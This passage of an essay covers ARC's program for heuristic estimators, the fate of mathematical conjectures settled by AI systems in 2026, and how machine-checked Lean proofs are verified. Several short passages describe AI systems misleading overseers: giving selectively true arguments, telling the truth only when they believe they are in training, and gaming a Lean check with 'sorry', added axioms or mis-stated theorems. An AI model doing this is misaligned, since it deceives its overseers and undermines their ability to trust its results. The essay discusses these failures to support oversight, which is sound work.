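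About 20 of the conjectures looked too hard for the authors to handle in an hour each. One is about whether finitely many evenly spaced sequences, all with different odd spacings greater than 1, can cover every whole number. Another is the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which concerns the rational solutions of certain cubic equations. Several others, such as the Grothendieck–Katz *p*-curvature conjecture, are hard even to state without specialist training, so the obstacle may have been the authors' limited knowledge of the field.

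Christiano and colleagues warn against taking these percentages too seriously, because they judged their own arguments without a formal standard for a good one. The sample is also favorable. Mathematicians usually have some reason to believe a statement before it becomes a famous conjecture, and many people think number theory suits this kind of reasoning unusually well. The survey measures how often people can find a heuristic argument and doesn't test whether the arguments are right.

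### A program that weighs arguments

Mathematicians judge heuristic arguments by experience and taste. Christiano and colleagues want a computer program that can judge them too. A proof checker takes a statement and a proposed proof, and returns true, false or no verdict. Their "heuristic estimator" would take a quantity and any number of arguments about it, and would always return a best guess, even with no arguments. It has to consider several arguments together because a new one can undercut an old one, whereas a single valid proof settles whether a statement is true.

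They list six properties that a good estimator should have:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- Estimates add up, so the estimate of *aX* + *bY* is *a* times the estimate of *X* plus *b* times the estimate of *Y*.
- Given a proof that *X* is at least 0, the estimator can take it as an argument and will never again put *X* below 0, whatever else it hears.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
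- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument gives a reason to think that *X* and *Y* are related, the estimate of *XY* is the product of their estimates.

The authors knew of no estimator that satisfied all six of these requirements, although they sound easy to meet. A simple estimator that always guesses the midpoint between the lowest and highest values that anyone has proved possible does not satisfy them. Let *A* and *B* each be 0 or 1, with definitions too complicated for anyone to prove more about them. Exactly one of *AB*, *A*(1 − *B*), (1 − *A*)*B* and (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*) equals 1, so the four estimates should add up to 1. The estimator guesses 1/2 for each, so its estimates add up to 2.

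A more sensible candidate works through a logical circuit one gate at a time and treats each gate's inputs as independent. On a small example with three random input bits, it estimates a 30/64 chance, or about 47%, that the circuit outputs 1. The true chance is 25%. The estimate is wrong because two of the gates share an input, which makes their outputs correlated. Tracking such correlations helps, but an estimator built to track them often gave "probabilities" below 0 or above 1.

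The harder problem is accepting good arguments without also accepting spurious ones. Suppose the estimator lets people prove any property of the primes and then treats the primes as a random set with that property, which is roughly how the correction for small divisors worked. If people can pick any property, they can steer the estimate to any conclusion they like. Christiano and colleagues therefore ask for stability. For a well-understood case such as the twin primes, some formal version of the argument should keep the estimate nearly fixed no matter what misleading arguments someone adds. They also suggest testing estimators on private examples, since a program could pass a public test by having the answers written into it.

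Selective evidence could mislead even a perfect estimator. Suppose *A*, *B* and *C* are each either +1 or −1, and the best guess for their sum is 0. Someone proves that *A* is +1, and the guess rises to 1. If *B* and *C* are both −1, the sum is really −1, so a valid proof has made the guess worse. A person who knew all three values could mislead the estimator this way on purpose, and so could an AI system whose training rewarded persuasive answers. An overseer can accept a checked proof of a claim no matter who wrote it, but the weight of a heuristic argument depends on how hard someone has looked for what it leaves out, and the system that produced the argument may be the wrong one to look.

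### Why ARC wants this for AI

An audit assumes that the unchecked answers resemble the checked ones. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how an AI system will behave without making that assumption. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* explains the difference with the problem of estimating how many numbers below 2³⁰ (about a billion) have an even number of prime factors. Each number that does scores +1, each number that does not scores −1, and the goal is to estimate the average score.

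Suppose that 520 of 1,000 randomly chosen numbers score +1 and the rest score −1. Their average score is 0.04, and ordinary sampling takes that as the estimate for all 2³⁰ numbers. The kind of method ARC calls mechanistic presumes at the start that the scores average zero and are unrelated to each other. Under that presumption, the 1,000 known scores give no information about the rest, so the estimate moves only to 40/2³⁰, which is practically zero. If the scores do behave like coin tosses, the true average is probably within a few hundred-thousandths of zero, so the mechanistic estimate is much closer than the sampling estimate. If the presumption is badly wrong, the mechanistic estimate can be too, and sampling would have revealed the problem.

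Heuristic arguments are appealing in practice because rare disasters are hard to rule out by testing. By the rule of three, ruling out a failure that happens once in a billion uses takes about three billion checks without a failure. A method that works from the system's internal structure could in principle estimate the probability of such a failure without observing one. ARC hopes to record the structure a model acquires during training, use it to estimate the probability of catastrophic behavior, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

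Heuristic arguments are also attractive because they could explain why a system gives good answers. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that an explanation of why a model is accurate in training would help predict when it will stop being accurate, for example if it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training.

### The objection, and a partial retraction

A researcher who spent about three months at ARC on a work trial thought that the program rested on a confusion. Independence assumptions often work in both statistics and number theory, but that may show only that simple patterns are common. It is no evidence for a single formal theory that contains both proofs and statistical estimates. The researcher compared this to DNA, which interests both chemists and information theorists without implying a grand theory that unites their subjects. Heuristic counts of the rational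 points on some elliptic curves are also consistently wrong unless they account for the points' sophisticated structure.

The critic later withdrew the central charge after a conversation with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The critic was persuaded by what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, the idea that if something very surprising is true, there is a reason for it. For example, a large circuit might never output 00000, although a random function with as many possible inputs would almost certainly do so for at least one of them. If the principle holds, something in the circuit's design explains this. The reason might be statistical. Perhaps the last output bit depends on only three input bits, which gives it a 1 in 256 chance of always being 1. Or the reason might be logical, if the circuit tests cases of a theorem that is true. A full account of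 why circuits do surprising things would need both kinds of reason, so it is sensible after all to look for one framework that includes both.

The critic still considers the twin primes a poor example for promoting the program, and expects logic and cryptography to limit it. Gödel's result about unprovable truths means that some surprising facts may have no reason that anyone can find. Cryptographers also believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that reading it reveals nothing beyond what running it would. ARC accepts that analyzing a finished model could be hopeless if someone had scrambled it this way. It proposes watching the model throughout training, while the structure is still forming, though nobody has yet shown that this works.

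### Progress in 2025 and 2026

An Alignment Research Center researcher described the group's theoretical progress in 2025 as the fastest since at least 2022. Much of the recent work follows from a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, the conjecture is that whenever people can estimate something by random sampling, a mechanistic method can estimate it at least as well. If this is true, someone could, for example, work out how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

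The clearest result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, May 2026), which studies simple neural networks with random weights. The usual way to find such a network's average output is to run many random inputs through it. Their method runs no inputs and instead calculates, layer by layer, how the network transforms the distribution of inputs. It describes the distribution using cumulants, which are the averages, then the variances and correlations, then finer measures of how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Including more cumulants usually makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

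Wu and colleagues proved that, at a fixed depth, the method needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy once the network is wide enough. In tests on networks 256 neurons wide, using the same amount of computation, its error was around 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four. With eight layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling.

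The results for rare events are the most relevant to safety. Using about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take, the method estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%. That many samples would usually contain no such event, and the rule of three would then give only an upper bound of about 1 in 1,900 on the probability.

All of this applies to untrained networks, whose random weights are the ideal case for presuming independence. Training gives a network structure that violates this presumption. When Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate another, the training worked but was slightly less efficient than the standard method.

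According to the Alignment Research Center (ARC) post, the group does not fully understand a single nontrivial example of how to turn learned structure into a better estimate. The post calls continued failure on this "a huge red flag." ARC also hopes to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons, but the post does not explain how that would work and expresses doubt that anyone at ARC could.

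Christiano, who returned in 2026 to lead ARC, divides the program into two bets. The first is that everything a computer program does has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than producing the behavior, which Christiano thinks is less likely than not. One argument for optimism, from the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, is that ordinary training might once have looked just as unlikely to work. A skeptic could have asked how a network without room to memorize that apples fall and pears fall would learn to compress such facts into a theory. Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and thinks that if the approach is going to fail, the group may well find out within a year.

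## How mathematicians' beliefs fared when proofs arrived

Mathematicians often believe an unproved statement partly because it has held in every case that anyone has checked. This can be weak evidence, even when there are trillions of cases.

### When the numbers misled

In 1919 George Pólya conjectured that, up to any limit above 1, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors. (Repeated factors count, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three.) The conjecture holds for every limit up to 906,150,256 and fails at the next one. C. B. Haselgrove proved in 1958 that it fails somewhere, about two decades before anyone found the first failure.

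The Mertens conjecture is similar, but it leaves out numbers with a repeated prime factor, such as 12. The conjecture is that, among the remaining numbers up to *n*, the count with an even number of prime factors and the count with an odd number never differ by more than √*n*. According to *Watching Over the Zeroes* (2018), this holds for every *n* up to 10¹⁴, and there are strong reasons to think it holds up to 10²⁰. But Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved the conjecture in 1985 by showing that the difference exceeds 1.06 × √*n* for some *n*, though their proof doesn't identify such an *n*.

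Bernhard Riemann suspected that li(*x*), the integral of 1/log *t*, always overestimates the number of primes up to *x*. It has done so everywhere that people have counted. Up to 100 million, for example, it gives 5,762,209, which is 754 too many. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that the number of primes overtakes li(*x*) infinitely often. Computations suggest a crossing near 1.4 × 10³¹⁶.

More counting would hardly have helped. On average, li(*x*) overestimates the number of primes up to *x* by about √*x*/log *x*, and the true count exceeds li(*x*) only when its fluctuations are larger than that gap. Littlewood showed that this happens, but the growth he could guarantee in the fluctuations, relative to that gap, is proportional to log log log *x*, which is about 1.2 at 10¹⁴ and still only 1.9 at 10³¹⁶. Going from a million cases to a trillion barely tests the claim, because the results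 would probably look the same even if it were false.

Heuristic arguments did better here. Suppose a coin toss decided whether each number has an even or odd number of prime factors. The running difference between the two counts should then eventually exceed any fixed multiple of √*n* and keep changing sign, so both Pólya's conjecture and the Mertens conjecture should fail. *Watching Over the Zeroes* dates the turn of opinion against the Mertens conjecture to the 1940s. By the late 1970s, specialists were convinced that they only needed better algorithms to refute it.

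### What 2026 settled

In 2026, AI systems proved or refuted many conjectures that mathematicians had held opinions about for decades. Several come from complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems need. P is the set of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP is the set of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for every problem in NP.

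| Conjecture | What it says | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | The number of primes up to *x* differs from li(*x*) by little more than √*x* | Proved |
| VP ≠ VNP | Computing a matrix's permanent, a relative of its determinant, takes more than polynomially many additions and multiplications | Proved |
| Unique Games | For certain simple systems of equations, telling the nearly solvable ones from the hopeless ones is NP-hard | Proved |
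| Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) | The logic problem 3-SAT needs exponential time | Refuted |
| Strong ETH | For more general versions of 3-SAT, no method is much faster than trying everything | Refuted |
| Unit distance | Among *n* points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows barely faster than *n* | Refuted |
| Jacobian | A polynomial map whose Jacobian determinant is a nonzero constant has a polynomial inverse | Refuted in three or more dimensions |
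| Polynomial Hirsch | A short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron | Refuted |
| Matrix multiplication exponent is 2 | Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes barely more than *n*² steps | False for methods that use only arithmetic on the entries; open for methods that work on bits |

Many of these results come with proofs that a computer has checked.

The matrix multiplication results surprised people both by improving on known methods and by ruling out the speed many had expected. The usual method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about *n*³ steps. Better methods had lowered the exponent to 2.376 by 1990, but it hardly changed for decades afterward. Many people expected the true value to be 2, the lowest possible because the answer alone has *n*² entries. In October 2026 OpenAI reached 2.25 for complex numbers, and a separate project extended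 this to other number systems. Bill Gasarch, a computer scientist who co-writes the blog Computational Complexity, thought then that 2.25 might be the best possible if nobody improved it for a month or so. He hadn't considered that someone might prove it. In November OpenAI proved that any method using only the four arithmetic operations needs at least *n*^2.25/2 multiplications and divisions, as Gasarch reported in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026).

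Gasarch had judged partly by how pretty the number was. *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) calls 2.371177, the record in August, too ugly to be the final answer, and 2.25 pretty enough. The same instinct fails for multiplying two *n*-bit numbers. Arnold Schönhage and Volker Strassen conjectured the pretty bound, *n* log *n*, in 1971, and others achieved it in 2019. OpenAI then beat it by a factor of (log *n*)^κ, where κ is 2⁻⁸². Contributors have since raised κ to about 1/21,000.

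### A false belief that did little harm

A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true," each with up to three alternatives. The question is whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every condition. Trying every choice for *n* variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods take about 1.31ⁿ, or 2^(0.39*n*). The Exponential Time Hypothesis is that, for some number *c* above zero, every method needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps.

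According to Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(*C* × *n* log log *n*/√log *n*) steps, where *C* is a constant. Since log log *n*/√log *n* shrinks toward zero as *n* grows, the algorithm takes fewer than 2^(*cn*) steps for every positive *c* once *n* is large enough, so the hypothesis is false.

The new method becomes faster than the older ones only on enormous inputs. The formula leaves *C* unspecified, but a rough estimate can be made by setting *C* to 1 and using logarithms to base 2. For a million variables the fraction is then about 0.97, so the new method would take about 2^967,000 steps and the older ones about 2^390,000. The new method is faster only when the fraction falls below 0.39, which happens at about 2⁵⁵⁰ variables, or 10¹⁶⁵. Using natural logarithms would lower the crossover to about 10⁷⁷, while doubling *C* would raise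 it to about 2^3,700. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Later algorithms may do better, but anyone who had relied on ETH to decide that a large, hard 3-SAT problem was out of reach would have been right about that problem despite being wrong about ETH.

The algorithm also doesn't speed up every problem in NP. Translating the traveling salesman problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears, and Fortnow notes that the best methods for that problem still take roughly 2ⁿ steps.

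Theorists lost more than practitioners. They had used ETH and its strong form to show that many other problems are hard. For example, the obvious way to find *k* people in a network who all know each other is to try every group of *k*, and if ETH were true, no method could do fundamentally better. *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* (2025) also built on both hypotheses. All these results have lost their support, but as Fortnow points out, that doesn't make them false. Finding the group of *k* may be just as hard as everyone thought. Only statements that imply ETH, such as its strong form, are disproved along with it.

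Researchers began looking for replacements for ETH within weeks. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) cites *After ETH: the k × k Clique Hypothesis* and *The k-Clique hypothesis is dead, for good*.

### What people had said beforehand

Few mathematicians write down odds. The best-known record is Gasarch's series of polls on whether P equals NP, a question that is still open. The third poll appeared in 2019 in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*. In 2002, 61% of respondents thought that P ≠ NP, rising to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019.

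Much of this apparent growth in confidence may come from the way Gasarch asked the question. In 2002, 22% answered that they did not know, but in 2019 he used a survey website that offered only yes or no. Among people who picked a side, 87%, 91% and 88% chose P ≠ NP in the three successive polls. In 2019, 99% of respondents known to have thought seriously about the problem chose P ≠ NP.

The polls had no question about ETH. One respondent in 2019, Paul Beame, suggested adding one and thought it plausible that the strong form was false even if P ≠ NP. Other accounts of the field's beliefs conflict. *Computational Math with Neural Networks is Hard* describes both hypotheses as "widely believed to hold," but the abstract of an Institute for Advanced Study talk, *A Tutorial on the Likely Worst-Case Complexities of NP-Complete Problems*, reported no consensus. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding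 Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow wrote that nobody could be completely confident of the strong form but that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove it in the near future, and it stood for another ten years.

In *Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity* (2018), the complexity theorist Ryan Williams gave probabilities of 80% for P ≠ NP, 70% for ETH and 25% for strong ETH. A single algorithm has since refuted both ETH and strong ETH, so they count as one test. His Brier scores for them are 0.49 and 0.06, which average 0.28, slightly worse than the 0.25 he would have got by answering 50% for each. Someone who had put 90% on both would have averaged 0.81. Williams warned, in a passage quoted on Stack Exchange, that the values were "nothing too rigorous" and that the order of the problems mattered more.

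Williams had doubted strong ETH for years, and called this a minority opinion in the slides of *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*. Evidence was only part of the reason. In Peterman's interview *MIT Complexity Theorist*, Williams says believing the hypothesis false was useful, because failed attempts to refute it kept producing ideas that solved other problems. Williams thinks others may have accepted it partly because it gave them a convenient picture, in which many textbook algorithms are the best possible. Williams recalls that Russell Impagliazzo, who helped propose it, deliberately called it a hypothesis and not a conjecture. Experts who are asked what they believe may therefore be reporting which assumption they find productive to work with.

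Littlewood and Paul Turán thought the Riemann hypothesis was false, and so did Alan Turing for most of his life. By 2004 a computation had confirmed it for the first 10¹³ zeros of the zeta function (the numbers the hypothesis is about). The Mertens conjecture is known to hold in more cases than that, but the coin-toss presumption counts against it and supports the Riemann hypothesis. By then, mathematicians had also proved versions of the Riemann hypothesis for finite fields.

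Researchers had less evidence about the Unique Games Conjecture. Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, found no consensus and tried to decide by asking which answer would make the world simpler and more natural. He guessed that the conjecture was false, partly because researchers had found it so difficult to construct hard examples. His guess was wrong, although he was an expert and had argued carefully.

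In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, Aaronson (2014) made the most confident argument for P ≠ NP, putting the odds at about 99%. Researchers have shown that tens of thousands of problems are in P, meaning that fast methods can solve them, and that tens of thousands of others are NP-complete. A fast method for any NP-complete problem would prove that P = NP. Aaronson's evidence is a long series of near misses, in which fast methods stop just short of what would prove P = NP. In the set cover problem, for example, the aim is to cover a collection of *n* items with as few of the available sets as possible. A simple fast method needs at most ln *n* times as many sets as the best solution. Guaranteeing even slightly better than ln *n* is NP-hard, so a fast method that did so would prove that P = NP. The method and the hardness proof are unrelated, yet they stop at exactly the same point, as if an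 "invisible electric fence" separated the problems in P from the NP-complete ones.

Aaronson used similar near misses to argue that 3-SAT needs exponential time, which turned out to be false. In one example, Aaronson and two colleagues had a method for solving a certain kind of game of size *N* in about *N*^(log *N*) steps, and a way to turn a 3-SAT problem with *n* variables into a game of size about 2^√*n*. Together, these solve 3-SAT in about 2ⁿ steps, which is no better than trying every assignment, but a slightly faster method for the games would have refuted ETH. Aaronson thought such coincidences would have no explanation if ETH was false. But the new algorithm beats exponential time by so little that the near misses would have looked much the same even with ETH false. They were good evidence that 3-SAT is very hard, but didn't help much in determining exactly how hard.

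### Are past surprises cherry-picked?

Emanuele Viola has decided that P = NP "after worrying about it for half his life," according to his author note in *Theory of Computing*. He and Richard Lipton both argued that the usual view, that P ≠ NP, might be wrong because the field had been surprised before. Viola added that researchers had found many more fast algorithms than proofs that no fast algorithm exists.

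In a reply, *NP is Hard* (2018), Fortnow accused them of cherry-picking a few results and ignoring the vast majority that went as expected. Fortnow compared this to expecting a lottery ticket to win because other tickets have won. All the major surprises, Fortnow wrote, came in the first two decades after researchers posed the question, with none on that scale since the early 1990s. Some later proofs were unexpected, but what they proved "surprised no one." Fortnow argued that impossibility proofs are scarce because proving that an algorithm exists takes only one example, while proving that none exists means ruling out infinitely many.

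Four years earlier, Lipton and Ken Regan had answered Aaronson more specifically in *Could We Have Felt Evidence For SDP ≠ P?* They noted that Aaronson's evidence was really for an exponential lower bound, and that P ≠ NP could be true even if 3-SAT took far less than exponential time. They also imagined researchers in the 1970s seeing fences around a class of problems much larger than linear programming, and concluding that it was also hard. Leonid Khachiyan later found a fast method for linear programming whose basic idea extends to that larger class.

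The exponential bound failed in 2026 and P ≠ NP is still open, which supports Lipton and Regan on the narrow point. The year's results also ended the long quiet period that Fortnow relied on. The refutation of ETH is a surprise about what is true, and so is the matrix exponent for anyone who expected it to be 2.

Fortnow's other arguments hold up better. The proof that VP ≠ VNP, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, confirmed what most people expected. Along with the matrix bound, it weakens Viola's point about the shortage of impossibility proofs. Many of the year's other results were surprising only because someone had proved them. In *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, Gasarch (2026) wrote that the proof of one such result, a new bound on coloring whole numbers, was a surprise, though the result itself was not.

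How much the fall of ETH should make people doubt P ≠ NP depends on what they believed before. If P = NP, then ETH is false. Williams put the chance that P = NP at 20% and the chance that ETH was false at 30%. Someone who held those odds and learned only that ETH was false should raise their probability that P = NP to 20/30, or about 67%. Someone who had put 1% on P = NP and the same 30% on ETH being false should raise it only to about 3%.

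The algorithm that refuted ETH runs only slightly faster than exponential time and doesn't extend to NP in general, so it achieves much less than P = NP would allow. The proof of VP ≠ VNP followed a month later. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow still believes that P ≠ NP and expects no proof in his lifetime, though he would be happy to be wrong about either.

### Why a base rate is hard to get

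An overseer would benefit from knowing how often widely believed but unproved statements turn out to be true. In the table of 2026 outcomes, three of the nine statements did, or three of eight if ETH and its strong form count as one. Gasarch's post describes two more conjectures that OpenAI proved, one by Paul Erdős and Turán about evenly spaced numbers and one by Erdős about distances between points. Adding those to the eight makes it five of ten. None of these fractions is a base rate, because people chose the examples after knowing the answers.

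Famous cases give a distorted picture of how often mathematicians' beliefs turn out to be right. In *Reasons to believe*, Aaronson observed that when decades of searching fail to turn up a mathematical object, it usually doesn't exist, and that the exceptions are fewer but better known. Pólya's and Mertens's conjectures appear in lists like this one because they failed. AI companies add another bias, since they announce the problems their systems solve and have less reason to list the ones their systems fail to solve.

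A false conjecture can also be easier to settle than a true one, because a claim about every polynomial map, for example, can be refuted with just one map. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), Terence Tao noted that the counterexample is extremely quick to verify, though brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it. The refutations of the unit distance conjecture, which The Decoder reported in May 2026, and of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which Gil Kalai discussed that November, also required examples rather than a proof covering every case. If false conjectures tend to be settled sooner, settled conjectures will be false more often than conjectures in general.

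Gasarch's 2019 poll asked people who believed that P ≠ NP to imagine three eminent theorists telling them that the question had been settled, but not which way. About 20% of the 89 who responded said they would switch to P = NP, as would Gasarch. An algorithm might be found suddenly, whereas a proof that none exists seemed a long way off. Several respondents pointed out that the choice of theorists mattered, because these three were known to believe that P ≠ NP.

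Even a large and fairly neutral list of conjectures may not help much in judging how often mathematicians' expectations are right. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (Lipton and Regan, 2019) describes a study by Ryohei Hisano and Didier Sornette of 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, of which mathematicians had settled 60 by 2012. In the simplest model that fit the data, each open conjecture had a 1% chance of being settled each year, so mathematicians would settle fewer than one of the remaining 84 a year on average. Hisano and Sornette thought that mathematics changes too much, and the data are too few, to support a meaningful conclusion. The rate also doesn't measure how often the answer is the expected one.

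A fairer test would fix the list of statements and their odds before anyone knows the answers, as Williams did in 2018. Most of the statements on his list are still open. He gave an 80% chance that two large complexity classes, NEXP and coNEXP, are equal, which Fortnow found "hard to fathom." Equality would mean roughly that every easily described logical truth has a short proof.

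## AI answers in mathematics, unchecked and machine-checked

Testers can grade an AI system's mathematics by checking only its final answers or by reading the arguments behind them. In early 2025, the two methods produced very different results for the same models.

### Right answers reached by guesswork

The research group Epoch AI designed FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, so that a program could mark the answers. Each answer is a number or other object that the program compares with the correct one. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model from early 2025, got 20% of the answers right with eight tries at each problem, and 32% when it could use Python. In *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a former contestant in high school competitions reports that, as far as they knew, the same model couldn't solve a single recent problem from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is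 for high school students but asks for proofs.

In 2025, Epoch AI asked fourteen mathematicians to read 29 of o3-mini's reasoning traces, the working notes that a model writes before it answers. They found that the traces showed extensive mathematical knowledge but relied largely on hunches. The model would recall a relevant theorem, guess the answer, and give it without trying to prove it.

In a problem that asks for the largest possible value, for example, a solver has to find an arrangement that reaches the value and prove that no other arrangement beats it. The proof is often the harder part. A program that checks only the final number gives full credit to a solver who finds the arrangement and merely assumes that no other beats it.

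An answer reached this way is still some evidence, because it comes from a heuristic argument and the benchmark measures how often this model's heuristic arguments turn out right. But benchmark writers choose questions with one definite answer, which they already know. There is no guarantee that an open problem has such an answer, so success on the benchmark is weaker evidence that the model is right about one.

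Guessing also becomes harder when the answer depends on many separate ideas. Bartosz Naskręcki, who wrote a problem for FrontierMath's hardest tier, analyzed eleven attempts at it. The problem asks for an exact large integer and takes seven steps, each needing its own insight. Only one attempt got the right number, although the eleven together had found most of the solution. A model that got each step right 71% of the time, independently of the others, would do about as well, since 0.71⁷ is roughly one in eleven. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* reports that a later Google model set a record at the time, scoring 29% on the easier tiers and 10% on the hardest, though the answers were still short.

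### Marking the whole argument

In March 2025, Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and colleagues tested leading models on the problems from that year's US Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the contest, so the solutions were very unlikely to be in the training data. Experts marked the full proofs, and none of the models, including o3-mini, got more than 5% of the marks. But by July, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had written correct proofs for five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

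Research proofs are harder to mark than contest proofs, which are short and have model solutions. First Proof showed this in February 2026, when a group of leading mathematicians posted ten problems from their own research and held back the solutions. At least a couple of the problems had been open for years before the organizers solved them, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). When the organizers tried the problems on existing AI systems, they got a confident proof for every problem, but only two were correct.

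OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten problems. Experts thought at least five of its proofs were likely correct and later decided that another, which they had first accepted, was wrong, according to PulseAugur's *OpenAI tests new model on challenging math proofs, achieving partial success*. Roughly six proofs are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the reversal is a reason for an overseer to treat a specialist's first favorable reading as evidence rather than verification.

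### 722 papers in one day

Eight months later, on October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. It withdrew three the next day, as reported in Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), so some later accounts give the total as 719.

The release doesn't give a success rate comparable to First Proof's. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, so the 372 are about 9% of them. OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. OpenAI had published every attempt for First Proof, but in October it published the successes, so the share of those that hold up depends on how they were selected as well as on the model's ability. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that each result took an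 average of only about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

Many of the papers came with a formal proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI said that it had formalized the main results of 300 of the 719 papers, or 42%, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has spent years promoting Lean, gives a higher figure of around 45% in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), probably because he counts every paper with any Lean code. By OpenAI's count, about 420 papers have no complete formal proof of the main result. The *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) reproduces the repository's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

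All three withdrawn papers were in the group without Lean code. One contained a sign error that ruined its argument, and the other two used the same construction, so the three withdrawals came from a single mistake. Three out of about 420 is 0.7%, which is a minimum because readers had had only a day to look for errors. Leech and colleagues count another 14 proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal for research at this level. Those 14 could have come from either group.

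More linked failures like this are possible because the papers depend on one another. One paper proves that no method can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers by addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof is 62 pages long and depends on new results in two other papers from the same release, so an overseer who wants to rely on it has to consider whether all three papers are correct.

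None of the 300 papers with Lean code had to be withdrawn, but few people had read them closely, and the results that OpenAI could formalize in time may have been the more straightforward ones. In a post excerpted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), Buzzard counts 290 theorems with Lean code and finds about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had published whatever code it had, finished or not, and never claimed that the code covered more. But a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean" could easily have assumed that its main theorem had been checked.

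### What a Lean check establishes

To formalize a result, a person or an AI system writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in Lean's language. A small core program, the kernel, then checks the proof, accepting each step only if it follows by fixed logical rules from the axioms or from something the kernel has already accepted.

In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal balls. The proof relied on so much computation that the referees gave up checking it after several years, 99% certain that it was right. Hales then led the project that produced a formal proof in 2014. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, written after the October release, Hales (2026) puts the consistency and reliability of mathematics above everything else about it.

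The great advantage of a machine-checked proof over a heuristic argument is that an overseer doesn't have to consider the author's motives. If the check is sound and the theorem means what people think it means, a proof from a dishonest system is as good as one from an honest mathematician.

Both conditions can fail. Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let the kernel accept something false, and there may be others. The word "sorry" in Lean code makes the checker accept a step without proof, and an author can also add an axiom that assumes the difficult part. These problems are fairly easy to deal with, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and anyone can run the proof through a second kernel that other people wrote. Buzzard's Xena post recommends running tests like these on any AI-written code, because a system that gets credit for passing the check may look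 for a way around it. As of November, nobody had run these tests systematically on the October papers.

The more serious difficulty is that the formal statement may not match the intended theorem. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is above 2. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so if someone writes the theorem for natural numbers and forgets the word "positive," an AI system can refute it in one line with 0³ + 1³ = 1³. Lean will correctly accept the refutation. The error is in the translation, and no kernel can catch it because the kernel has no access to what the author meant.

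A person still has to check the translation into Lean, but that takes much less reading than before. One of the October papers proves that the zeta function, which controls how regularly the primes are spaced, has no zeros in a certain strip. The paper is 199 pages long, but the formal statement is nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, the library that Lean users share, so Leech and colleagues see little room for rigging. An earlier OpenAI release of ten results came with a file that lists the exact Lean statement of each main theorem. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a reader can check the translation by reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages.

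Checking twelve statements is manageable, but hundreds are a lot of work, especially when each one rests on specialized definitions that an AI system also wrote. Leech and colleagues report that four days after the October release, nobody had confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems. Google DeepMind gives a similar warning in *Formal Papers*, its collection of AI-formalized research: Lean has checked the code, but people still need to verify that the statements are faithful to the papers. They also need to verify how the code states the large theorems it cites from elsewhere.

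Mathematicians who build these libraries worry about rushed formalization. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI, but they expect a badly run effort to do lasting damage. For example, later work could build on a poor definition and still pass the check.

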